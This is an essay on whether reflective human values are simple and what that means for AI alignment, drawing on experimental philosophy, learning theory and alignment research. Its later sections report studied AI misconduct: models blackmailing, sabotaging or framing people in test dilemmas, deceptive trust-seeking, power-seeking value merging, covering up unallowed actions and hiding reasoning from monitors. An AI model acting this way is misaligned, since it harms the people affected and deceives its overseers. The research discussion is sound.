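Even trained philosophers are swayed by arbitrary details of how a question is presented. The survey included two well-known dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

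Most of the philosophers who took a side would not push the man. Among those who refused, 83.6% would switch the trolley if they had answered the switching question first, but only 67.1% would if they had answered the footbridge question first. This is likely because some had just refused to sacrifice one person for five and wanted to be consistent. If so, the order mattered *because* they were trying to make their judgments fit together, which is also how people are supposed to approach reflective equilibrium.

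Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman had already found such effects among philosophers. In 2015 they reported that the effects persist despite training and expertise, even when participants have to pause and consider other versions of the case. These results give some support to the theoretical reasons for expecting order to matter. But Bourget and Chalmers found no significant order effects in nine other pairs of related questions, so they suspect that effects this strong are the exception. After years of thinking about both dilemmas, a philosopher might also give the same answers regardless of which came first.

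### Choosing a life inside the machine

The most familiar evidence that people value more than pleasure is that many refuse to enter the experience machine. In Robert Nozick's thought experiment, the machine would give someone any experiences they liked, and they would not remember having entered it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) presented Nozick's version to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality.

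If people who refuse to enter an experience machine were only reluctant to leave the life they knew, idealization would presumably remove the reluctance. Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and to decide whether to leave it. In one version, reality was a maximum-security prison, and only 3 of 24 chose it. Writers often cite this result as proof of attachment to the status quo, but most people would avoid prison whatever they thought of machines. In another version, reality meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and opinion was about evenly divided. That is better evidence of attachment to the status quo, since the real life sounds very pleasant.

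Weijers changed the original scenario in steps, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) summarizes the results. Removing distracting details raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12. Saying that the stranger had already spent half their life in the machine, so that neither choice was the status quo, added another 12. With all three changes, 55% of students favored the machine. Attachment to the status quo therefore explains part of the usual result, but removing it left students almost evenly split rather than in agreement that only pleasure matters. Weijers concluded that this scenario is not strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

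A later study suggests that many people who refuse the machine are attached to particular people. Weijers asked 140 American adults about a version in which the machine would be much more enjoyable than ordinary life, and 42% thought accepting was best for them. He told another 101 that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, so they would never see them again whether they accepted or not. Of this group, 68% would accept. People seem to care less about living in reality once the people they love have left it, but love and friendship are also on Frankena's list.

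Choosing the experience machine doesn't show that someone cares only about pleasure. A person who values both pleasure and reality may give up reality for a large enough gain in pleasure, just as someone who loves the countryside may move to a city for a much better job. A better test keeps the pleasure equal. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recounts, Rowland asked people to choose between two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, and more than 90% chose the real one.

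According to the encyclopedia, this study is badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. That is a serious fault, but hedonists forced to choose between lives they considered equal should have split more evenly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer raise a harder objection. They think people prefer the real life in such comparisons because it does some good for others. If so, participants were expressing a moral concern rather than a belief that reality is good for the person living in it.

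All these studies record quick reactions to strange stories. In Weijers's first study, a third of those who rejected the machine gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Guido Löhr found the same kind of mistake among 46% of philosophers who preferred reality and 39% of other people who did. Philosophers were also only slightly more consistent across different versions of the story. The large majority against the machine in the 2020 survey therefore doesn't reliably show what philosophers would think after removing every bias.

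In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because of biases such as risk aversion. He adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But users of Second Life meet other real people there, which the machine does not allow.

### Whether slower thinking favors one measure

The psychologist Joshua Greene offers a reason to expect reflection to simplify morality. *Deep Pragmatism* (Greene, 2013) compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which work well for familiar problems, such as getting members of one group to cooperate, but badly when groups with different moralities have to live together, because each group's reactions favor its own way of life. People then need manual mode, which is slow reasoning.

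One of Greene's examples is a typhoon that strikes a poor coastal region. When people imagined being there on vacation, more than 60% thought they had an obligation to donate. When they instead imagined that a friend was there and could show them everything by phone, only about 30% did. Greene doubts that distance matters morally. He thinks people evolved to help those nearby and should use reasoning to correct for this. He would then count everyone's happiness equally, which he calls a "common currency" for groups that otherwise disagree.

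The experimental evidence that reflection pushes people this way is mixed. Paxton, Ungar and Greene tried to make some participants more reflective by having them solve puzzles in which the tempting first answer is wrong. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* notes that this made them more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. In a second experiment, participants read an argument defending consensual sex between siblings, as in Haidt's story. A strong argument persuaded them more than a weak one, but only if they had extra time to think. The second result is arguably more important here, because it shows reflection weakening a judgment that people often keep even after they lose their reasons for it.

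Other methods have given conflicting results. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, time pressure reduced utilitarian answers in some experiments, increased them in another and had no effect in others. The paper also reports that thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms. Greene's theory would not predict this, since utilitarian answers override norms such as the one against killing. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* adds that selective citation has made the evidence for Greene's theory look more consistent than it is.

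A utilitarian answer may also have little to do with reflection. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* describes how some people reason their way past an aversion to harming one person to save several, while others feel little aversion in the first place. Idealization might strengthen people's reasoning, but few people would want it to weaken their empathy.

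Even people who would switch the trolley may not be reasoning as utilitarians. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* reports that people consider switching acceptable but not required, and that they object to switching when it would only replace one death with another. A utilitarian would say that switching to save more lives is required, and would see nothing wrong with replacing one death with another. Most pluralists would also recommend saving five lives instead of one, so a preference for doing so is little evidence of a single underlying value.

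A further difficulty is that manual mode doesn't reliably lead to impartiality. In one of Greene's own experiments, four players could each keep some money or put it in a common pool, which the experimenters would double and share equally. Players contributed less after recalling a time when careful reasoning had worked out well, apparently because thinking slowly reminded them that they could lose by being generous. Some philosophers who reason carefully have also ended up as egoists rather than utilitarians.

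Greene may still be right that groups with different values need a shared standard for settling disputes. But people can use a shared standard without giving up their other values. He admits that his standard would require people to do things that don't feel right, which suggests that they would still hold the values it overrides. His standard is a good candidate for an agreement between people with many values, and such an agreement can be simple even if their values are complex.

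### What language models show

AI language models can reason about a moral question at length, and they have learned from more moral writing than anyone could read. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tested whether one utility function could account for the choices. Larger models had more coherent preferences. For example, they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models have value systems that "go beyond simply parroting training biases".

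Coherence is not simplicity, though it does shorten a description. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 possible pairs, so a record of arbitrary choices takes 4,950 bits. Coherent choices follow from a ranking of the outcomes, and identifying one ranking takes only

log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits.

If the ranking follows a simple rule, such as preferring whichever outcome leaves more people alive, the description could be far shorter still. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models come closer to having a ranking, but this doesn't show that the ranking follows a simple rule.

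The coherence is also incomplete. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared about 150,000 model answers with human survey data and found a stable core of values in advanced models. But a model could answer the same question differently each time, and the models did not reflect the diversity of human values.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that comes closer to reflection. Models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions in 54 runs, and researchers classified the values in the first and last versions. Three values appeared across all the models, while others were typical of only some. Acknowledging uncertainty was common in Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but appeared in only one run each for GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini. Claude Sonnet never named safety as a value in its nine runs, although Grok, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 did.

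This looks like partial convergence with lasting differences, as the third view would predict. But the classification recorded which values appeared, not how long a description of them would be. Developers also train each model to express certain values, so both the shared values and the differences may reflect what the companies rewarded. Upbringing can similarly influence the values people reach through reflection, though it doesn't involve grading millions of their answers.

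Training on human writing creates another problem for drawing conclusions about humans from models. Philosophers publish arguments for theories more often than they describe living contentedly without one, so a model that produces a tidy principle may have learned what finished moral reasoning usually looks like. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may offer "polished reconciliations" where people really disagree, or retreat to safe abstractions that don't decide whose interests should give way. Models also lack many of the attachments that make human values hard to compress, such as attachment to a daughter, so a model can only describe a refusal like that of the father who wouldn't take the pill.

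Researchers could separate some of these influences by training copies of one model to hold different values and then giving them all the same arguments. If copies that began with long lists of values all ended with the same short list, the developers' choice of values could not explain the convergence, though the human writing they were all trained on still might.

### A direct test

A study of human reflection would need participants who differ in how much they want a simple theory. Researchers might recruit 600 people from several countries, including religious believers, committed utilitarians and people who have never read any philosophy. At the start, each person would judge 200 moral and personal choices and write down the principles behind their answers. They would also say how many of those judgments they would give up for a simpler set of principles.

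Researchers could then pay participants to reflect for one day a week over two years. Participants would learn relevant facts, meet people affected by the choices, hear the best arguments for rival theories, and revise their principles or judgments whenever they wanted. Nobody would tell them to simplify. Researchers would randomize which theory each participant studied first, and a comparison group would answer the same questions without going through the program. Some choices should involve real money or time, because ethicists' stricter views seem to have little effect on their behavior.

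AI tutors would make such a program much cheaper but could distort it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities toward personal concerns. At least some participants should therefore work without AI, and everyone should answer again some months after the program ends.

Counting the words in people's principles would be a poor measure of length. A better one adds the cost of whatever the principles fail to predict:

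total length = bits in the principles + Σ log₂(1/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a reader who knows the principles would give to the person's actual judgment in case *i*. Vague principles predict badly, so they score well on the first part and badly on the second. A fixed language model could serve as the reader and supply both numbers. It would already know a lot about typical human values, which would make ordinary values look shorter than unusual ones. Comparing each person's total before and after, with the same model, would reduce this problem.

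The number of cases also affects the result. In an invented example, a single principle takes 40 bits to describe and predicts 80% of someone's yes-or-no judgments, while a list of principles takes 150 bits and predicts 99%. Including the bits needed to correct wrong predictions, the totals over 50 cases are about 76 bits for the principle and 154 for the list. Over 200 cases, they are about 184 and 166, so the list becomes the shorter description. The study should therefore use the same number of cases at each stage and include many chosen to show where people's values differ.

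If reflection leads to a short description, the totals should fall substantially for most participants, including those who didn't initially want a simple theory. If many values survive, the totals should stay roughly level or rise, even after participants correct their factual mistakes and hear the best case for a single principle. If the result depends on who reflects and how, the final totals should vary with participants' initial taste for simplicity or with the theory they studied first. Two years is short compared with the reflection imagined in idealization, so totals that had stopped changing by the end of the program would be better evidence than totals that were still changing.

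## Whether simple values would make alignment easy

Suppose such a study found that nearly everyone's total kept falling until their values fit on a page. Alignment, the work of getting an AI to want what people want, would still require developers to identify the right short value, express it in a form a machine can use, and make an AI pursue it. A short description makes a value easier to express, but it is less clear how much it would help developers identify the value or make an AI pursue it.

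### Writing the answer in directly

Dai thought the complexity of values should affect which research plans people choose. If the right values are as complex as a patchwork of evolved drives, nobody will ever *hard-code* them, meaning write them directly into an AI's program, so people can rule out any plan that depends on doing so. He took this to be one of Yudkowsky's main arguments for CEV, which leaves the AI to work out the values from humans. If the right values might be simple, somebody could find them within a few decades and hard-code them, and CEV would no longer be the obvious best plan.

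Hard-coding is shorter whenever K(V) is less than K(F|H), that is, whenever the values take less space than the instructions for finding them. Those instructions aren't easy to write either. According to Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on the complexity of value, nobody knows a simple rule for inferring humans' true values from observations of them.

In the same entry, Yudkowsky suggests that simple values would remove some of the problems expected with AI. Some of these problems are hard to patch, as the wishes made to the Outcome Pump were, and others appear only when an AI moves to a new setting. If five lines of code could specify what to do and what not to do, he thinks developers would probably find those lines while fixing early failures, and both kinds of problem would go away. He adds that the thesis bears on whether to worry more about malicious people or well-meaning mistakes. If five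 lines were enough to specify a good goal, such mistakes would presumably be the smaller danger.

Nobody has proposed a simple goal that looks safe to give a powerful AI. Dai considered this weak evidence that none exists, because the number of goals short enough to write by hand is enormous. A page of 2,500 characters, with 100 possible symbols, allows 100^2,500, or 10^5,000, different texts. He is right that people have examined almost none of them, but with so many possibilities, a safe goal would also be hard to find without a good idea of where to look.

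Dai said that someone who expects to accept a form of utilitarianism after reflection might do better to work out its exact form than to design CEV. They wouldn't have to wait for other utilitarians to agree, since they would only be looking for the form they themselves would endorse. The participant who had pointed out how many versions of utilitarianism there are replied that even small doubts about many separate questions make a mistake somewhere probable. On this view, a confident utilitarian has a reason to skip the "coherent" part of CEV, which consults everyone else, but should still want an AI to extrapolate their own values. That seems right for anyone who hasn't finished reflecting.

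Dai himself preferred to work on the underlying questions in metaethics and philosophy first, rather than hard-code values. He said this preference needed an argument other than the complexity of value.

### How many examples a learner needs

Developers now mostly train AI systems on examples instead of writing the systems' goals by hand. A standard result in learning theory relates the number of examples needed to learn a value to the length of its description.

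Suppose the value is a rule that fits into *n* bits, and a learner picks any rule of that length that agrees with all its examples. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong verdict in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and with *m* of them with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*m*). There are 2^*n* rules, so the chance that any bad rule agrees with every example is less than 2^*n* × e^(−ε*m*). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

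m ≥ (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01. A 100-bit value then needs about 7,400 examples and a 10,000-bit value about 694,000.

Learning the longer value takes about 94 times as many examples, but both sets are small by current standards. Even if each example ran to 2,000 words, the larger set would contain about 1.4 billion words, while developers train large language models on trillions. The required accuracy matters as much as the value's length. Learning the 100-bit value to within 0.01% would take about 739,000 examples, more than learning the 10,000-bit value to within 1%.

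The formula leaves out computing time, and finding a rule that fits can be very slow even when the rule is short. It also assumes that the examples are labeled correctly. People can only label cases by what they value now, so a learner that agrees with every label will learn their present preferences, including those they would drop after reflection. If those preferences are complex, the learner has to learn a long rule, even if a short one would describe the values people would hold after reflection.

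The formula fails altogether when new cases differ from the examples. Yudkowsky warns that the data may leave part of a value undetermined. Suppose every good life in the training data belongs to a conscious person. Then "this person is happy" and "this thing behaves like a happy person" fit the data equally well, and more examples of the same kind won't distinguish them. The two rules give different answers only once an AI can build things that behave happily but feel nothing. Yudkowsky thinks it would be very bad if the data left 50 bytes of a 1,000-byte value undetermined. Fifty bytes are 400 bits, so as many as 2^400 rules could fit the data perfectly.

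If values had a simple core, as Yudkowsky thinks truth-finding does, an AI trained on a small but varied set of moral problems might learn that core and do well on unfamiliar problems too. He doubts that values have such a core, so he thinks an AI's good behavior on some problems is little evidence of how it would behave on a very different one. He would distrust even an AI that kept giving correct moral answers to problems unlike any in its training, because he thinks it would more likely have learned to say whatever made its programmers trust it.

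"Say what the programmers want to hear" is also a short rule. When the programmers label some cases wrongly, this rule fits their labels better than the right value does. A learner that prefers simple rules will therefore find the right value only if every other rule that fits the data at least as well is more complex.

### Diamonds and cheeseburgers

One commenter on Yudkowsky's entry doubted that the length of a description of human values matters much in practice. Even if humans wanted nothing but diamond, the commenter thought, they wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact version of that goal.

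They would hesitate because someone would have to decide whether a crystal with a trace of boron counts as diamond, whether one that lasts an hour is worth as much as one that lasts a billion years, and whether to risk all the diamond in the universe for a small chance of a hundred times as much. The AI might also discover that matter doesn't work as the specification assumed. Nobody could correct a mistake about any of this afterward.

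A reply to the commenter suggested that people might not have to commit so soon. If they were unsure only about humanity's long-term future, and had a simple and robust way to tell good outcomes from catastrophes in everyday tasks, they could build a limited AI for those tasks and decide about the long-term future later. But even everyday tasks may be hard to specify. An AI told to paint all the cars pink shouldn't go on to fill the galaxies with pink cars, and an AI with a pause button should stop when somebody presses it. If these requirements also need long specifications, people would have to solve much of the problem before they could safely build even the limited AI.

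A participant in the 2011 discussion also argued that if values are simple but nobody knows what they are, people can only give an AI their own confused state of knowledge, which isn't simple. For the hedonist with twelve open questions, the right answers take only 19 bits to specify. But a hedonist who is unsure has to tell the AI how likely each of the 531,441 possible theories is. If the twelve questions are independent, 24 probabilities are enough. If they are connected, as when a view about copies depends on a view about consciousness, the hedonist might need a separate probability for every theory. At 7 bits each, these come to about 3.7 million bits, almost 200,000 times the length of the right answers.

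The AI would also need to know what evidence would settle the questions, and the natural source is people who have thought about them for longer. So an uncertain hedonist needs indirect specification, much as a pluralist does. Dai replied that the difference still matters, because someone who expects a simple answer has a chance of finding it, unlike someone who expects a complex one. But he was thinking of decades of research, and the participant's point holds for any AI built before that research succeeds.

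Another participant asked Dai to consider an AI that only makes cheeseburgers, rather than one that takes over the world. It should make a burger on request without burning the world with molecular machines or killing the neighbor's dog for meat. The participant thought such an AI would need to know a lot about humans as well as cheeseburgers, and saw no relevant difference between this task and solving the world's problems.

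Dai thought a simple goal might be enough for the burger. The AI could count it as bad if anything consequential except a cheeseburger crossed a certain boundary around the kitchen. Most of the difficulty is then in deciding what is consequential, which takes knowledge of what people care about. Heat, noise and the smell of onions will all cross the boundary, and so might a slow poison in the burger. The rule also wouldn't protect a dog that had wandered into the kitchen, because it only covers what crosses the boundary.

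Dai also said that he wanted what he would want on reflection, not just particular jobs done. He thought it plausible that specifying this took less information than specifying how to do one small job without disturbing anything else. If so, reflective values could be simple while everyday helpfulness stayed complex. A hedonist's kitchen robot would still have to take into account that its owner dislikes pickles, can't afford saffron and doesn't want anyone reading the letters on the counter. People will judge an AI by how it handles such details long before they finish reflecting, and they are unlikely to keep one that ignores them.

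### Simple goals of the wrong kind

An AI might also end up with simple values that nobody intended. Ngo thinks this could happen through value systematization, the same process by which people come to see their old values as special cases of a broader one. In *Value systematization*, he expects advanced AIs to begin with a mixture of values connected to what earned reward in training. People would approve of some, such as honesty and obedience. They would approve of others, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools, only in some situations. The rest, such as *appearing* trustworthy or stockpiling resources, would be there because people had rewarded them by mistake.

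Ngo expects an AI with this mixture to behave acceptably at first, because a serious betrayal would conflict with many of its values. The danger comes when it simplifies those values. Curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling might merge into "gaining power over the world". Emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might merge into "gaining influence over humans". Each of these broad goals is easy to state and covers the old values fairly well, but pursuing it without limit would be disastrous.

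Some mergers would be harmless or even welcome. Obedience and human morality might combine into a goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, which is close to CEV. But Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict which merger would happen in an AI, or to notice afterward which one had. An AI that once valued honesty for its own sake might keep telling the truth only because this helped it gain influence. The change might also come late, when the AI first faced a situation unlike its training. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

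If human values are complex, a merger of this kind will almost certainly take an AI further from them. If they are simple, the merger might take the AI closer, but their simplicity offers only modest protection because many other simple goals would fit the AI's starting values just as well.

Ngo considers the theory very speculative. Training favors simple solutions to some extent, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps models apply what they have learned to new tasks. But other features of training favor conservatism. Each training step changes a network only slightly, and developers may want models whose core values don't change, since those are more reliable. Ngo also thinks AIs may have less need to simplify than people do, because the human brain is more limited in size and in how much data it learns from. If a bad goal rarely affected what an AI did, further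 training might remove it and leave the AI with ordinary human values.

The commenter who compared simple principles to shortcuts thought that people come to value a shortcut for its own sake only because they forget why they adopted it. An ideal agent would remember the reason, so it could plan with a simple principle and keep its original values. But if Ngo is right that such values are often too vague to keep unchanged, a better memory won't protect an AI's first values, and how clearly training has defined them matters a great deal.

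### What language models already know

Language models have made it much easier to express complex values. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this should have changed some minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He accepts that they never thought an AI would fail to *understand* human values. But he recalls them treating it as hard to produce an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad about as well as a person can. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares said the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room, was a fairly realistic picture of AI. He explained that the instructions had left out other things Mickey cared about.

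Barnett thinks GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had come close to solving that problem. When people asked it whether an outcome was good, it usually gave a sensible answer. It also generally did what they meant instead of what they literally said. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 stated its judgments in text that people could read. Barnett concludes that because human values are complex, an AI has to learn them instead of having them written in by hand, but that little else follows. He doesn't think this requirement makes alignment hard.

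The usual reply is that an AI could understand exactly what its developers intended without caring about it. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes points out that people can understand what natural selection "intended" sex to be for without disapproving of contraceptives. Soares has long said that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at any chosen goal, and relatively little of it is choosing the goal. If that is right, simple human values would save developers only a small part of the work. Barnett replies that his argument was never about whether GPT-4 cares.

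Some readers thought Barnett was relying on easy cases. One accepted that models answer ordinary moral questions well but argued that a more powerful AI needs a more exact goal, so human-level judgment could still fail badly in an AI far more powerful than any human. Barnett considers this standard unreasonable and says Yudkowsky's early essays didn't set it. He points out that in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the missing information was only what the wisher would have said about each outcome. He reads CEV as something to hope for in an ideal world rather than a condition for survival.

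Barnett's case is strong for present preferences, which GPT-4 learned from human writing. It offers little evidence about reflective values, since hardly any of that writing comes from people who had finished reflecting. But it does weaken one advantage of simple values, because developers gain much less from values that can be described on one page if a model can learn complex values from existing text.

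Developers can now write down the values they want in ordinary language. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior the company intends for them. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) give its length as 20,000 words on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*. At six characters a word, that is about 120,000 characters, or 48 pages of code, whereas Yudkowsky's informal test allows only one. The length causes no difficulty because the model has already learned what words like "honesty" mean, so cutting the document to one page would save almost no work. Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to the document, and a shorter one wouldn't obviously change that.

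### Whether good behavior carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well training can make a model act on the values it has read about. It used fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could get its way by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging a competitor's research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

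They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%. However, training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehavior in broader audits.

A very different set of examples worked just as well on the dilemmas. In these examples, a *user* faced a moral dilemma and Claude gave advice. They took up 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of about 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

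They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later training.

The learning formula can't predict such results, because the advice and the stories were so unlike the test. Giving reasons probably helps because it narrows down the rules that a model might have learned. If an AI simply declines to blackmail someone, it could be following any number of rules, including "be careful with emails about affairs", but fewer rules fit if it also explains what is wrong with coercion. These results are some evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that good behavior on a few kinds of moral problem wouldn't extend to others.

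It doesn't show that the values behind the behavior are simple, since the models learned from a long constitution. It also doesn't show what a model would do where plausible moral theories disagree. Hedonists, pluralists and nearly everyone else condemn blackmail, so a model could pass these tests without having learned which moral theory people would accept after reflection.

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could learn different values if their earlier documents discussed different specifications, because the examples fit both sets of values. This is the problem of undetermined bytes in a real system, but it also gives developers a way to influence which values a model learns.

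AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could improve their methods only because public tests for these faults existed. Nobody has a test that scores a model on what humanity would want after ideal reflection, and we wouldn't gain one just because those values were simple to describe.

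By the end of the year, people at the same company gave a less encouraging account. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, had been investigating cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take.

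The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that training on cases like the test worked only narrowly, and that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They also warned that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Together, the results suggest that values learned in training can carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet count on it.

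A developer who can't predict how training will generalize may have to rely on the model's own reflection going well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger thought most current models were fairly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. Asked to choose between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, and that of a typical human, he said it would be close and that he would probably pick Claude. His comparison concerns the values each would reach by reflection, and a model could reach good values that way whether a description of them was long or short.

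That reflection may be getting harder to observe. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model like this began to merge its values in the way Ngo describes, its written reasoning might not show it. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor the network's internal activity directly.
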